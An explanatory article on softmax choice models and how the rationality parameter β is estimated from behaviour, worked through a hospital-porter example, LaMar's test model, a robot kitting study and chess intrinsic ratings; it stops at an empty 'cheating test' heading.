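# Inferring skill and rationality from behaviour with softmax choice models

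## Softmax choice and the rationality parameter

A softmax choice model predicts the actions of someone who usually picks the better option but sometimes errs. Suppose a supervisor wants to know how good a new hospital porter is at finding the way from the stores to a ward. The porter mostly takes the right turns, but sometimes stops to think or sets off the wrong way. Counting these mistakes gives only a crude answer, because some waste ten seconds and others ten minutes. The softmax model takes the seriousness of each mistake into account. Minor errors are common even among competent people, serious ones are rarer, and a single number, β, sets how quickly errors become rarer as they become more serious. Researchers in robotics, psychology, educational testing and game analysis find the β that best fits the choices they observe and interpret it as a measure of skill or rationality.

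The model's other common name, the Boltzmann model, comes from a distribution in statistical mechanics with the same formula.

### From costs to probabilities

To use the model, the supervisor must first describe the task as states, actions and costs. A state is everything about the present situation that matters for what comes next, which here is the porter's location and the trolley's destination ward. The actions are the moves the porter can make in that state, and the cost of each is the time it takes. Other tasks can be described the same way. For golf, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, define the state as the hole, the score, the stroke number and the ball's position, an action as a choice of club and type of shot, and the cost as 1 per stroke.

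Suppose the porter has reached a junction, and the ward is four minutes away down the left-hand corridor. Turning left takes 4 minutes. Standing still for a minute and then turning left takes 5. The right-hand corridor leads away from the ward, so a minute along it, a minute back and the original four make 6. These totals are the costs-to-go of the three actions, and their negatives are the action values. In general, the action value Q*(s,a) is the total reward (or minus the total cost) of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards.

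Because Q* assumes that every later choice is optimal, it judges the porter's current turn alone, and a later mistake counts against the later choice. Where chance plays a part, as in golf, Q* is an average over the possible outcomes, so a sensible shot is still sensible if a gust carries it into a pond. The value gap of an action is how much worse its value is than that of the best action in the same state. At the junction, the gaps are 0, 1 and 2 minutes.

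The softmax model turns these values into probabilities:

P(a|s) = exp(β Q*(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s,a′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every action a′ available in the state, and makes the probabilities add up to one. For the porter's junction the formula gives these figures:

| Action | Cost-to-go | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 4 min | 33.3% | 50.6% | 99.3% |
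| Wait | 5 min | 33.3% | 30.7% | 0.7% |
| Turn right | 6 min | 33.3% | 18.6% | 0.005% |

At β = 0 the porter chooses each action with equal probability. At β = 5 the porter almost always chooses the best action if the alternatives cost at least a minute more. The probabilities depend only on the differences between costs, so moving the ward ten minutes further away raises the costs to 14, 15 and 16 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each extra minute of cost multiplies an action's odds by exp(−β), which is about 0.61 at β = 0.5 and 0.007 at β = 5.

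The parameter β therefore has units. A β of 0.5 per minute is the same as a β of 0.0083 per second, and neither figure means much without the scale of the costs. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) makes the general point that choices reveal only the product of β and the scale of the rewards, so any claim about the right amount of noise is "vacuous without fixing the reward scale".

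### Why the exponential?

Many other rules also favour better actions, so the choice of the exponential needs a justification. For example, a porter could take the best turn nine times in ten and otherwise pick at random, which would make waiting and going the wrong way equally common.

The oldest argument starts from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. The axiom's core is the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. At β = 0.5, the odds of turning left rather than waiting are 1.65 to 1. If cleaners close the right-hand corridor, the probabilities of turning left and waiting rise to 62% and 38%, but the odds remain 1.65 to 1.

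Deriving the exponential requires both IIA and the assumption that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values. Suppose a one-minute advantage gives odds of r to 1. If left is one minute better than waiting, and waiting is one minute better than right, then the odds are r to 1 for left over waiting and for waiting over right, so they must be r × r to 1 for left over right. Advantages add while odds multiply, and if a bigger advantage always means better odds, only an exponential function has this property. The argument needs at least three actions, because with only two there is no second set of odds to multiply by, and any rule in which the odds rise with the difference in value satisfies both assumptions.

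Luce was thinking of human choosers, but he did not claim that his axiom was true of them. According to Decision Science News, he proposed it as a simple theory with surprising consequences, so that where people violated a consequence, researchers could see which assumption needed work. IIA does fail in some ordinary situations, notably when several options are nearly identical.

The same formula can be derived by assuming that the porter always picks the action that looks best but sees the values through noise. The porter perceives each action's value with a random error, drawn independently from a Gumbel distribution (a bell curve with a long right-hand tail), and takes the action with the highest total. If the distribution's scale is 1/β, the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax ones. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative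 Judgment*, showed that when there are three or more options, no other distribution of independent errors gives Luce's rule. The standard deviation of the error is about 1.28/β, so a porter with β = 0.5 typically misjudges each option by about two and a half minutes, and one with β = 5 by about fifteen seconds.

Economists often use the same formula but assume that the chooser makes no errors. They interpret the random term as factors the chooser knows about and the analyst does not. For example, the porter may have taken the longer corridor because the short one has a bad floor for trolleys. Under this interpretation, a low β reflects the analyst's ignorance rather than the chooser's poor judgement. Reading β as skill therefore requires assuming that the random term represents the chooser's errors.

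The maximum-entropy argument is also about the observer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) traces it to work by Ziebart and colleagues from 2008 and 2010. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Suppose the supervisor has no record of individual turns and knows only that the porter's choices at this junction lead to an average cost-to-go of 4.68 minutes. Many distributions over the three actions have that average. The most spread-out of them, which assumes the least beyond the average, is the softmax distribution with β = 0.5. This gives a cautious forecaster a good reason to use the formula, but it doesn't explain how the porter made the choices.

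Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, do offer one. Their example is an antelope that has to pick a direction of flight from a predator, and which would be eaten long before it had compared all the possible paths. Thinking has a price, so a sensible decision-maker stops short of the perfect answer. Ortega and Braun model a decision as a shift from starting probabilities p₀, held before any thought about the case at hand, to final probabilities p. They assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on probabilities, that costs add up over successive steps, and that less probable results cost more to reach. Those assumptions force the cost to be logarithmic, and the decision-maker then maximises

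Σ p(x) U(x) − (1/β) Σ p(x) log( p(x) / p₀(x) )

where U(x) is the gain from option x. The first term is the expected gain and the second is the bill for the thinking. The solution has p(x) proportional to p₀(x) exp(βU(x)), which is the softmax formula whenever the starting probabilities are equal.

For the porter, choosing at random takes 5 minutes on average. Choosing with the probabilities in the table's β = 0.5 column saves 0.32 minutes and requires thought equivalent to 0.16 minutes, so it is worthwhile. Always turning left would save a full minute, but at this β the thought required would be equivalent to 2.2 minutes. On Ortega and Braun's account, β therefore measures the porter's resources for working things out. At β = 0 the porter falls back on p₀, which could be a habit rather than random choice.

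Pitis gives the most recent axiomatic treatment, which, unlike Luce's, covers sequences of decisions. He separates chance, which is what the environment does, from choice, which is what the agent does. The usual axioms of expected utility govern chance. For choice, he imposes IIA twice. The odds between two actions may depend only on the difference in their values, and the probability of an action may depend only on how much the agent would lose if that action were unavailable. He also assumes monotonicity, so that better actions are more likely and improving an action never makes the set of available actions worse. With three or more actions, these conditions hold if and only if, for some β > 0, the agent chooses by softmax and values each state at (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ(s,a)).

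For the porter's junction at β = 0.5, that last expression comes to −2.6 minutes, although even the best corridor takes 4. This is the average result of the porter's noisy choices, −4.7, plus an entropy bonus of 2.0, which Pitis interprets as the value of being able to choose rather than having the outcome imposed. When such bonuses feed back into the values of earlier actions, the results are soft action values, which differ from Q*. So for a task with many steps, the full theorem supports softmax over soft action values, which is not quite the formula given above. The r × r argument, the first step of Pitis's proof, works for any set of values, including Q*.

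Pitis also uses his axioms prescriptively, which matters more for measuring people. He asks what an artificial agent should do at a choice point, and he contrasts this with Luce's aim of modelling human choice. A proof that a well-designed agent should choose by softmax does not show that porters do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people in general do, because human errors are often systematic (framing effects, anchoring, misjudged probabilities) and a model with only noise cannot represent such errors.

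### Running the model backwards

Inverse planning reverses the usual step from goals to actions. It infers a person's goals, beliefs or abilities by asking which of them would make a planner act as the person did. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used the idea early on, and the phrase appears in the title of a later paper, *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe). By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal given the observed actions is proportional to the probability of those actions given the goal, multiplied by how likely the goal was to begin with. A softmax model supplies the probability of the actions given each goal.

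β came into this work as a helper. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to infer what an expert was trying to achieve (the expert's reward function) from a record of states and actions. They made the probability of each recorded action proportional to exp(α Q*(s,a)) and multiplied the probabilities across the record. Their α is the β used here, and they describe it as the degree of confidence the observer has in the expert's ability to choose actions with high value. A footnote concedes that α is really one more unknown, and then treats it as "just a parameter" for simplicity.

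This kind of confidence strongly affects what an observer can conclude. Suppose the supervisor is unsure whether the trolley is for the ward on the left or for another ward, four minutes away down the right-hand corridor, and considers the two equally likely. The porter turns right. The odds in favour of the right-hand ward are now 2.7 to 1 if β is 0.5, and about 22,000 to 1 if β is 5. Here β is a nuisance parameter, a number the observer needs only to infer something else, in this case the trolley's destination.

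If the supervisor instead knows that the trolley is for the left-hand ward, the same right turn is evidence about the porter's navigational ability. The turn has a probability of 18.6% if β is 0.5 and 0.005% if β is 5, so it is roughly 4,100 times as likely from the weaker navigator. A long record of turns would narrow β down further. The observer uses the same formula in both cases but takes a different quantity as known. If the supervisor knows neither the ward nor the porter's ability, they cannot tell from one right turn whether the porter is a poor navigator heading left or a good one heading right.

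Baker and colleagues' 2009 study falls somewhere between these two uses. Sixteen people watched animated dots move through mazes on a 17-by-9 grid and rated how likely each of three marked goals was. The researchers checked which inverse-planning model best matched the ratings. Each model had a parameter β, which they call the level of determinism. In the simplest model, the agent has a single fixed goal, so only a low β can explain a detour. The paper gives the example of a woman in the street who stops, turns and runs back the way she came. In the simplest model she can only be erratic, but in a second she may have changed her mind, and in a third she may have finished an errand on the way. The second model matched the ratings best in the first experiment, with β at 2.0 and a 25% chance of a new goal after each step.

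The fitted value of 2.0 describes how much noise the viewers seemed to expect from a moving agent. It doesn't measure anyone's skill at mazes, because the experimenters had laid out the dots' paths themselves. The woman in the street is a more useful example for anyone who wants to measure skill, because her apparent β depends on which goals the model includes. If the model doesn't include posting a letter as a possible goal, posting one looks like incompetence.

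### Temperature, and a warning about notation

Many papers describe the noise in choices by a temperature, τ = 1/β. Choices become noisier as the temperature rises, just as hotter particles in physics spread over more states. Ramachandran and Amir give their distribution a temperature of 1/α in this sense.

The letter β is used for both temperature and its inverse. Pitis points out that Rafailov and colleagues, in their work on training language models from human preferences, write β for the weight on a penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. In the notation used here, that weight is 1/β. Ortega and Braun multiply utility by β throughout, which makes it an inverse temperature, but in one passage they refer to gas particles "at temperature β". A reader who assumes the wrong convention can easily rank the most reliable person in a study as the most erratic. To avoid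 this mistake, the reader can check whether the parameter multiplies or divides the value inside the exponential.

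## Estimating a person's skill from their actions

The supervisor needs a record of many decisions to estimate β with any precision. Each entry must give the trolley's destination, the porter's state and the action the porter took.

### The procedure

The first step is to run a planner, a program that searches for the lowest-cost way to reach a goal. For each recorded state, the planner computes the cost-to-go of every available action, including those the porter didn't take, because the denominator of the softmax formula sums over all of them.

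Next, the supervisor picks a candidate value of β, works out the softmax probability of each recorded action and multiplies these probabilities together. The product is the likelihood of that β, meaning the probability of the whole record if the porter's β had that value:

L(β) = P(a₁|s₁,β) × P(a₂|s₂,β) × … × P(a_T|s_T,β)

Multiplying the choice probabilities is correct only if each choice is independent of earlier ones, given the state and β. A porter who learns the building during the shift, or tires towards the end, violates this assumption, and the estimate is then a kind of average over the shift.

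Repeating the calculation for many values of β shows which of them makes the record most probable. That value is the maximum-likelihood estimate. But the supervisor usually knows something before the shift starts, for example that few porters choose at random and few are perfect. A prior distribution over β expresses this knowledge, and Bayes' rule combines it with the record:

P(β | record) ∝ L(β) × P(β)

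The result is the posterior distribution. Researchers often report only its peak, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, although its width shows how uncertain that estimate is.

The supervisor can update their estimate after each action instead of waiting for the end of the shift. They multiply the current distribution by the probability of that action under each β, and use the result as the prior for the next action. The order of multiplication doesn't matter, so updating a hundred times gives exactly the same posterior as processing a hundred actions at once.

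### Twenty junctions

Suppose the porter passes 20 junctions with two exits each, and the wrong exit always adds one minute to the trip. The probability of taking the best exit is then 1/(1 + exp(−β)). If the porter takes it 18 times, the likelihood peaks where this probability equals 18/20. The odds are then 9 to 1, so β = ln(18/2) = 2.20.

The standard error depends on how sharply the likelihood falls away from its peak. For n two-way choices with value gap Δ and probability p of the best action, it is about 1/√(nΔ²p(1−p)), which here is 1/√(20 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.75. A rough 95% interval for β runs from 0.7 to 3.7. A porter takes the right exit two-thirds of the time at the low end of that range and 97% of the time at the high end, so twenty decisions give only an imprecise estimate of β.

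Now suppose the porter takes the best exit all 20 times. Every increase in β makes this record more probable, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. The probability of a perfect record is 0.38 at β = 3, 0.87 at β = 5 and almost 1 at β = 10. The supervisor can therefore rule out a weak navigator, but can hardly tell a very good one from a perfect one. Any finite estimate depends on the prior. The table shows the MAP estimates under two normal priors, both with a standard deviation of 1:

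| Best choices | No prior | Prior mean 2.75 | Prior mean 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 2.20 | 2.41 | 2.04 |
| 20 of 20 | infinite | 3.40 | 2.85 |

The prior matters in both rows, but more in the second, where the record sets no upper limit.

Each choice also pulls the estimate up or down. Xu and Ji (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, derive the size of this pull by comparing the value gap of the chosen action with the average gap expected under the model in that state. The estimate rises if the actual gap is smaller than expected and falls if it is larger. For the porter at β = 2.20, the expected gap at each junction is 0.1 minutes, so the pull is 0.1 upwards for a correct turn and 0.9 downwards for a wrong one. One error therefore cancels nine correct turns. Without a prior, the estimate settles where the total expected gap equals the total actual gap.

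### LaMar's measurement model

Ramachandran and Amir used β only to help infer an expert's goals. LaMar's *Markov Decision Process Measurement Model* (2017) held the goals fixed and used β to represent a test-taker's ability. It appeared in the 2018 volume of *Psychometrika*, a journal of psychological and educational measurement. A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

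LaMar wanted to solve a problem with computerised science tests. A pupil may take dozens of steps through a simulated experiment, and a mark for the final answer ignores nearly all of them. But marking each step by hand is impractical even in small tasks. LaMar (2014) points out in *Models for Understanding Student Thinking using Data from Complex Computerized Science Tasks*, a doctoral thesis containing an earlier version of the work, that noughts and crosses alone has 5,478 legal positions. LaMar's model instead uses a planner to compute action values, which serve as scores for every possible move.

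The model belongs to the same family as item response theory, the standard statistical framework for exams, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Here each state acts as a question, and the differences in value between the available actions determine its difficulty. In a choice between two actions, the probability of choosing the better one is 1/(1 + exp(−β × gap)), where β is the person's ability and the gap is the difference in value. Because β multiplies the gap, a person with β = 0 chooses each action with probability 1/2, however large the gap is.

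The most useful value gaps for a test therefore depend on the skill of the people taking it. LaMar plots the probability of a correct choice for value gaps from 0.5 to 4 and finds that large gaps separate weak players from very weak ones but show little about strong players, who almost never get such decisions wrong. By the standard error formula above, a decision with a gap of 1 carries about 37 times as much information as one with a gap of 4 for someone with β = 2.2. For someone with β = 0.3, the decision with a gap of 4 carries about 12 times as much as the one with a gap of 1.

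LaMar's action values differ slightly from Q* because LaMar recomputes them for each β, assuming that the person will keep making mistakes at the same rate. One of the thesis's examples is a small game of peg solitaire, in which the player removes pegs by jumping others over them and tries to leave only one. In one position, the right move is worth 4.6 points to a player with β = 2 but only 4.0 to a player with β = 0.5, who may well make mistakes later. The three wrong moves are worth 2.9 to both. The stronger player finds the right move 90% of the time and the weaker one 32%. With Q*, the weaker player's figure would be about 40%. A low β in LaMar's version therefore makes the person choose less carefully between the values and also lowers the values of good moves that need careful play later. The drawback is that the planner has to solve the whole task again for every candidate β.

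LaMar gives β a log-normal prior, which keeps it positive, and estimates the prior's centre and spread from the whole group of test-takers. In a simulation with 200 artificial players on four solitaire boards, this procedure recovered the true β values accurately up to a ceiling. Players with β above roughly 2.0 to 2.6, depending on the board, played perfectly at least 60% of the time, and their estimates levelled off, the same problem as with the porter's 20 out of 20. The artificial players were built to follow the softmax model, so the simulation tests the estimation procedure but not whether real people choose this way.

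To study real people, LaMar used *Microbes*, a game in which pupils equip a microbe with mitochondria and chloroplasts and then steer it through a tank. The thesis analyses 238 middle-school pupils, 148 of whom took a 24-question cell biology test afterwards. The β estimates from the best version of the model correlated with test results at 0.52, compared with 0.38 for the best model that used only wins and losses. For that version, LaMar looked at the data, left out the 50 pupils who never bought any equipment, and re-estimated two of the reward settings. The simplest version, with every reward fixed in advance, still reached 0.51, so the advantage over wins and losses doesn't depend on this adjustment. LaMar suspects that some of the 50 had not worked out how to buy equipment, in which case their low β reflects trouble with the controls.

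Later work has mostly tried to avoid the repeated planning. Xu and Ji train a single value function on everyone's recorded play and let β vary between people. On the largest of LaMar's four boards, this cut the running time from 371 seconds to 19. They also report smaller errors in β, but this comparison is less convincing than the running times, because LaMar's simulation seems to have estimated each player's β separately from each game, and pooling the 50 games per board would by itself greatly reduce the error. *A Continuous-Time Dynamic Choice Measurement Model for Problem-Solving Process Data* (2019) replaces the planner's values with a measure of each action's effectiveness that the researcher specifies, and also models when people act, which requires more assumptions.

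### The kitting study

LaMar computed β after the test-takers had finished. A robot working beside a person would need to estimate their skill during the task, while it could still help a novice. In *Incremental estimation of users' expertise level*, Carreno-Medrano, Dahiya and colleagues (2019) tested whether β could provide this estimate.

Carreno-Medrano and colleagues used a computer simulation of kitting, which means collecting the parts for an assembly job and laying them out on a tray. To place one part, a participant brings its container to an unloading area, unloads the part, puts it in the right place on the tray and returns the container. Space is limited, so participants who work in a poor order have to move containers more. Every action counts equally and has a predictable result. Participants were asked to use as few actions as possible. The researchers recruited 35 people through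 Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 28 completed all seven tasks. The first task was for training, and the other six ran from easy to hard twice.

The simulation has over 4 million valid states and 200 to 400 possible actions, too many for a planner to list. The researchers used A* search, which extends the most promising partial plans first, guided by a lower bound on the work remaining. They calculated this bound by counting the containers that a participant still had to move and the parts still to place. Unlike LaMar, they used Q*, which doesn't depend on the participant, so they didn't have to rerun the planner for each candidate β.

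They classified actions as optimal, redundant or mistaken, and applied the softmax formula to these three categories instead of to individual actions. The candidate values of β ran from 0.5 to 5 in steps of 0.1, with a normal prior of mean 2.75 and standard deviation 1. They chose this prior because they expected almost everyone to make an error or two but nobody to act entirely at random.

To check the estimates, Carreno-Medrano and colleagues ranked the participants in each task by β and by the total number of actions they had taken. They then computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is −1 if one ranking exactly reverses the other.

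In the training task, which was easy, the correlation was −1.0. The other six tasks gave these figures:

| Difficulty | First round (tasks 2 to 4) | Second round (tasks 5 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −1.0 | −0.999 |
| Medium | −1.0 | −0.929 |
| Hard | −0.998 | −0.975 |

The average correlation over all seven tasks is about −0.985. The researchers compare this with 0.412 and 0.427 from an earlier method by Milliken and Hollinger, and conclude that their own β estimates are good indicators of performance.

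### Why the correlation is almost −1

Correlations this close to perfect are very rare in studies of human behaviour, and here there is a simple reason for them. Write V(s) for the smallest number of actions that will finish the task from state s. An action that takes the participant from s to s′ uses up one action and leaves at least V(s′) more, so its cost-to-go is 1 + V(s′). The best action in s has a cost-to-go of V(s). The value gap of the action is therefore

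gap = 1 + V(s′) − V(s)

An optimal action brings the end one step closer and has a gap of 0. A redundant action leaves the distance to the end unchanged and has a gap of 1. A mistake that takes one more action to undo has a gap of 2.

Now add up the gaps over a complete record of T actions, from the starting state s₁ to the finished tray. The ones add up to T. Each intermediate V appears twice, once with a plus sign as the state the participant reached and once with a minus sign as the state they then left, so all of these cancel. Only the two ends remain. V is 0 for the finished tray, which gives

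total gap = T − V(s₁)

The gaps add up to exactly the number of actions taken minus the minimum needed. For example, suppose a porter is four minutes from the ward, stands still for a minute, walks a minute the wrong way and then makes no more errors. The trip takes seven minutes. The gaps are 1, 2 and then five zeros, and their total of 3 equals 7 − 4.

The total gap is also what determines β. Taking the logarithm of the softmax likelihood gives

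log L(β) = −β × (total gap) − Σ log Z(s,β)

where Z(s,β) is the sum of exp(−β × gap) over the options in state s, and the sum of logarithms runs over the states the participant visited. Suppose that every state offers an optimal, a redundant and a mistaken category of action, with gaps of 0, 1 and 2. Z is then the same everywhere. Writing m for the minimum number of actions, the formula becomes

log L(β) = −β(T − m) − T log Z(β)

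Within a task, only T in this formula differs between participants. The maximum-likelihood β makes the expected gap per action equal the actual average, 1 − m/T. A larger T means a larger average gap and so a lower β, and adding the same prior for everyone can't reverse the order. In a task that needs at least 40 actions, someone who takes 44 gets a β of 2.5, someone who takes 50 gets 1.7 and someone who takes 60 gets 1.2. In this idealised case, the rank correlation between β and the number of actions must be −1, apart from ties caused by the grid of β values.

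The correlation would be −1 even if all the participants were equally skilled. If we simulated 28 identical participants with a true β of 2, some would finish in fewer actions than others by luck, and the fewer actions a participant took, the higher their estimated β would be.

In the real task, unlike the idealised case, some states may lack a redundant or a mistaken option. Z then depends on the participant's route, and two people with the same T can get different estimates. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues explain the lower figure for task 6 by the type and timing of errors. They say that later errors weigh more heavily, and mention two participants who each made five non-optimal choices, one of whom made all five at the start. But a product of probabilities doesn't depend on the order of its factors, so timing can matter only because the options differ between early and late states.

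The correlations help check that the planner and the estimation code work, but they provide almost no evidence that β measures a lasting skill. Such evidence would require an outside measure of skill, such as chess players' ratings. The comparison with Milliken and Hollinger's 0.41 and 0.43 is also not fair.

The same cancellation happens in any task without chance, whatever its costs, because the total gap equals the total cost minus the lowest possible cost. The β estimated from a complete record of such a task is therefore mostly a rescaled score. When chance is involved, luck affects the final cost but not the value gaps. If a golfer chooses the best available shot and the ball lands in the pond, the bad luck adds a stroke to the score, but the gap is 0. β can then differ from the score, and in principle it should be the better measure of the golfer's decisions.

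The link is also weaker when researchers don't know the true action values. Xu and Ji applied their method to 1,133 episodes of *Wake: Tales from the Aqualab*, an open-ended science game, using values learned from the game logs. The correlation between β and the total reward in an episode was 0.58. As with the kitting result, both numbers were computed from the same actions, and Xu and Ji had kept mainly the steps at which the reward changed noticeably. They present the correlation as a check on plausibility, and say that reward in such a game also reflects detours and different styles of exploration.

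### Estimating before the task is finished

The kitting study also tested estimates from the first 5 actions, the first 10 and so on, and these results are more informative. After k actions, the gaps add up to k minus the progress so far (the reduction in V since the start), rather than to the final excess. A robot can compute this sum partway through the task, before anyone knows how many actions the participant will take.

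In four of the seven tasks, β estimates from the first 5 to 10 actions had a moderate correlation of −0.4 to −0.6 with the final number of actions. The other three tasks needed 15 to 20 actions to reach that level. After 25 actions the correlation was −0.7 or stronger in almost every task, though task 7 needed 15 more. The tasks differed because people made mistakes at different points. In task 1, up to 45% of participants made non-optimal choices within the first ten actions, and most of these choices came from people who ended up taking the most actions. In task 4, hardly anyone made a mistake at the beginning, so the early actions barely distinguished more skilled participants from less skilled ones.

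Some of this correlation is also built in, because actions wasted early count towards the final total. If early and late waste were uncorrelated, and early waste accounted for half of the variation in the total, early waste would still correlate with the total at √0.5, or about 0.71. If it accounted for a third, the correlation would be about 0.58. A correlation of −0.7 after 25 actions, in tasks where the longest records ran to about 75, is therefore weaker evidence of a stable difference between people than it looks.

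Carreno-Medrano and colleagues also tried to sort participants into experts and novices. For each task, they counted participants as experts if their total number of actions was at least 0.6 standard deviations below the mean, and as novices otherwise. They used the complete records to set a value of β that divided the two groups, then checked how early estimates from partial records put people on the correct side of it. In task 2, which was easy, it took between 10 and 30 actions to identify all the novices and 35 to 40 to classify everyone. In task 4, which was hard, 20 actions were enough to identify the novices. In general, the method identified novices sooner than experts.

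The porter example suggests that this is because errors carry more weight than correct choices. At β = 2.20, one error outweighs nine correct choices, so a few mistakes are enough to identify a novice, while identifying an expert takes a long run without mistakes. The prior may also contribute. Everyone's estimate starts at 2.75, so in any task with a higher dividing value, everyone is first labelled a novice, and that label is correct for the real novices by default. The perfect accuracy on complete records is unsurprising, because the dividing value came from those same records and β ranks people almost exactly as the number of actions does.

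Even with these reservations, the study shows that the method can work while a person is still doing the task. On average, it could tell novices from experts after seeing 33% of the novices' errors, leaving the rest for a robot to prevent. The researchers calculate that a robot that guided people along the best plan as soon as it identified them as novices would improve performance by 24.4% on average. The study did not test such a robot, and the figure assumes that people would follow its guidance.

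A stricter test would compare the β estimated from the first 25 actions with the number of actions wasted after the 25th, so that no error counted toward both measures. An even better test would use the β from one task to predict performance in the next. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues mention that the posterior from one task could serve as the prior for the next, but they estimated β separately for each task. They already had the data for such a test, with seven tasks from each of 28 people.

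## Testing the estimate against chess ratings

Chess has an independent measure of skill, which the kitting study lacked. Chess engines, programs that analyse the game, can assign a value to every move available to a player. Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, are calculated from the results of a player's earlier games, not from these values. So if a skill estimate computed from moves agrees with Elo, the agreement isn't an automatic result of how the two are calculated.

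The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, and a player rated D points above the opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) points per game. A 400-point lead gives an average of 0.91 points per game. A player's rating rises after a better result than predicted and falls after a worse one. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, masters start at 2200, grandmasters are usually above 2500, and world champions since 1972 have been rated around 2800.

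Moves also supply far more data than results do. A professional may play only 50 games in a year, as Regan (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, but those games contain about 1,500 important decisions.

### From engine values to move probabilities

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) is the best-known attempt to measure chess skill from moves. For each position, Regan and Haworth use a chess engine to calculate the difference in value between each move and the engine's best move. These values are in pawns, so +1 means an advantage worth roughly one extra pawn.

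Regan and Haworth then shrink the gaps in lopsided positions. In more than 150,000 games, players lost more value per move when one side was ahead, and their average error was almost twice as large with a lead of just over half a pawn as in level positions. They therefore measure values on a logarithmic scale, ln(1 + x), where x is the size of the advantage. On this scale, losing half a pawn gives a gap of 0.41 from a level position but only 0.18 from a two-pawn lead.

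Each move with scaled gap δ then gets a weight

y = exp(−(δ/s)^c)

and a probability p = p₀^(1/y), where p₀ is the probability of the best move, set so that all the probabilities add up to one. The parameter s, which they call sensitivity, is the size of gap at which the player starts to discriminate between moves, so a smaller s means a better player. The parameter c, consistency, controls how strongly the player avoids large errors as compared with small ones.

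Plain softmax is what remains if the gaps are left unscaled, c is 1 and each probability is simply proportional to y. In that case s would be the temperature, 1/β. The fitted values of c are all close to 0.5, so the real model is some way from plain softmax. The table shows its predictions for a level position with three moves, using the values of s and c that Regan and Haworth fitted to players rated 2700 and 1600:

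| Move | Player rated 2700 | Player rated 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 74.3% | 64.6% |
| 0.2 pawns worse | 25.5% | 29.2% |
| 1 pawn worse | 0.2% | 6.1% |

The two players choose the best move at fairly similar rates. The main difference is that the weaker one gives away a whole pawn about 28 times as often.

The rule for turning weights into probabilities also violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If only the first two moves were available, the stronger player would favor the best one by 2.9 to 1. Adding another move exactly as good as the best raises the odds of the original best move over the inferior one to about 14 to 1, whereas plain softmax would leave them at 2.9 to 1. Regan and Haworth say their rule gave better results than simple proportions, but they give no figures for the comparison.

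They also abandoned maximum likelihood, because the s and c it produced badly mispredicted both the average error and how often players agreed with the engine. With plain softmax, maximum likelihood would have matched the average error automatically, but with their more complicated formula it doesn't have to. They instead fitted s and c to how often players chose the best, second-best and later moves. Their results therefore support the general idea of inferring skill from value gaps, but are weaker evidence for plain softmax with a single β.

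### Agreement with Elo

Regan and Haworth collected tournament games from 2006 to 2009 in which both players had ratings within about 10 points of a round number, from 1600 to 2700. They also collected games from 1991 to 1994 and from 1976 to 1979, covering smaller ranges of ratings. Each group contained roughly 5,000 to 25,000 moves. They left out the first eight turns of each game, repeated positions, and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. The engine, Rybka 3, needed six to eight hours of processor time to analyse an average game.

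Pairing players of equal rating makes this a strong test. In every group the average result is exactly half a point per game, so the results within a group don't indicate its level. Any agreement with Elo has to come from the quality of the moves.

Regan, Macieja and Haworth, in *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, convert s and c into a single number on the Elo scale, the Intrinsic Performance Rating (IPR). The average error in a player's own games would be a poor basis for it, because some games are more difficult than others. They therefore take the fitted s and c and calculate the average error that such a player would make on a fixed set of positions from world championship games. A straight line converts this expected error into a rating:

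IPR = 3571 − 15413 × expected error per move

These are some of the results for 2006 to 2009, with errors in scaled pawns:

| Elo | s | c | Chose engine's first move | Average error | IPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.078 | 0.503 | 56.3% | 0.056 | 2690 |
| 2400 | 0.098 | 0.483 | 51.8% | 0.074 | 2422 |
| 2100 | 0.134 | 0.486 | 47.7% | 0.102 | 2099 |
| 1900 | 0.159 | 0.474 | 45.0% | 0.125 | 1834 |
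| 1800 | 0.146 | 0.442 | 45.4% | 0.122 | 1785 |
| 1600 | 0.165 | 0.431 | 42.9% | 0.137 | 1561 |

The researchers fitted the line using only the 2006 to 2009 groups rated 2200 and above, so the close match at the top of the table is partly a result of the fitting. The other groups are a fairer test. All six groups from 1600 to 2100 have IPRs within 91 points of their Elo ratings, and all ten groups from earlier decades are within 70. Players rated 1900 made slightly larger errors than those rated 1800, but an estimate based only on moves still recovers the rating of a large group quite accurately.

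The estimate is much less accurate for individuals. Regan's IPR for Paul Morphy in his 1858 match against Harrwitz is 2433, based on 232 moves, with a 95% interval from 2130 to 2735. Regan suspects this interval is too narrow and suggests widening it by a factor of 1.4. For elite tournaments up to early 2012, the IPR over nearly 52,000 moves was 2742, close to the players' average rating of 2760. The IPRs for single tournaments, with 900 to 6,100 moves each, ranged from 154 points below the players' average rating to 115 above it.

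The engine's limited strength is another weakness. Regan and Haworth estimated that Rybka, at the search depth they used, played at a rating of about 2650 to 2700, no better than the strongest players in their sample. Some of the errors attributed to those players may therefore have been the engine's. Stronger engines have since removed most of this problem, but it will remain in any field where the best available planner is only as good as the people it is used to evaluate.

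### The cheating test

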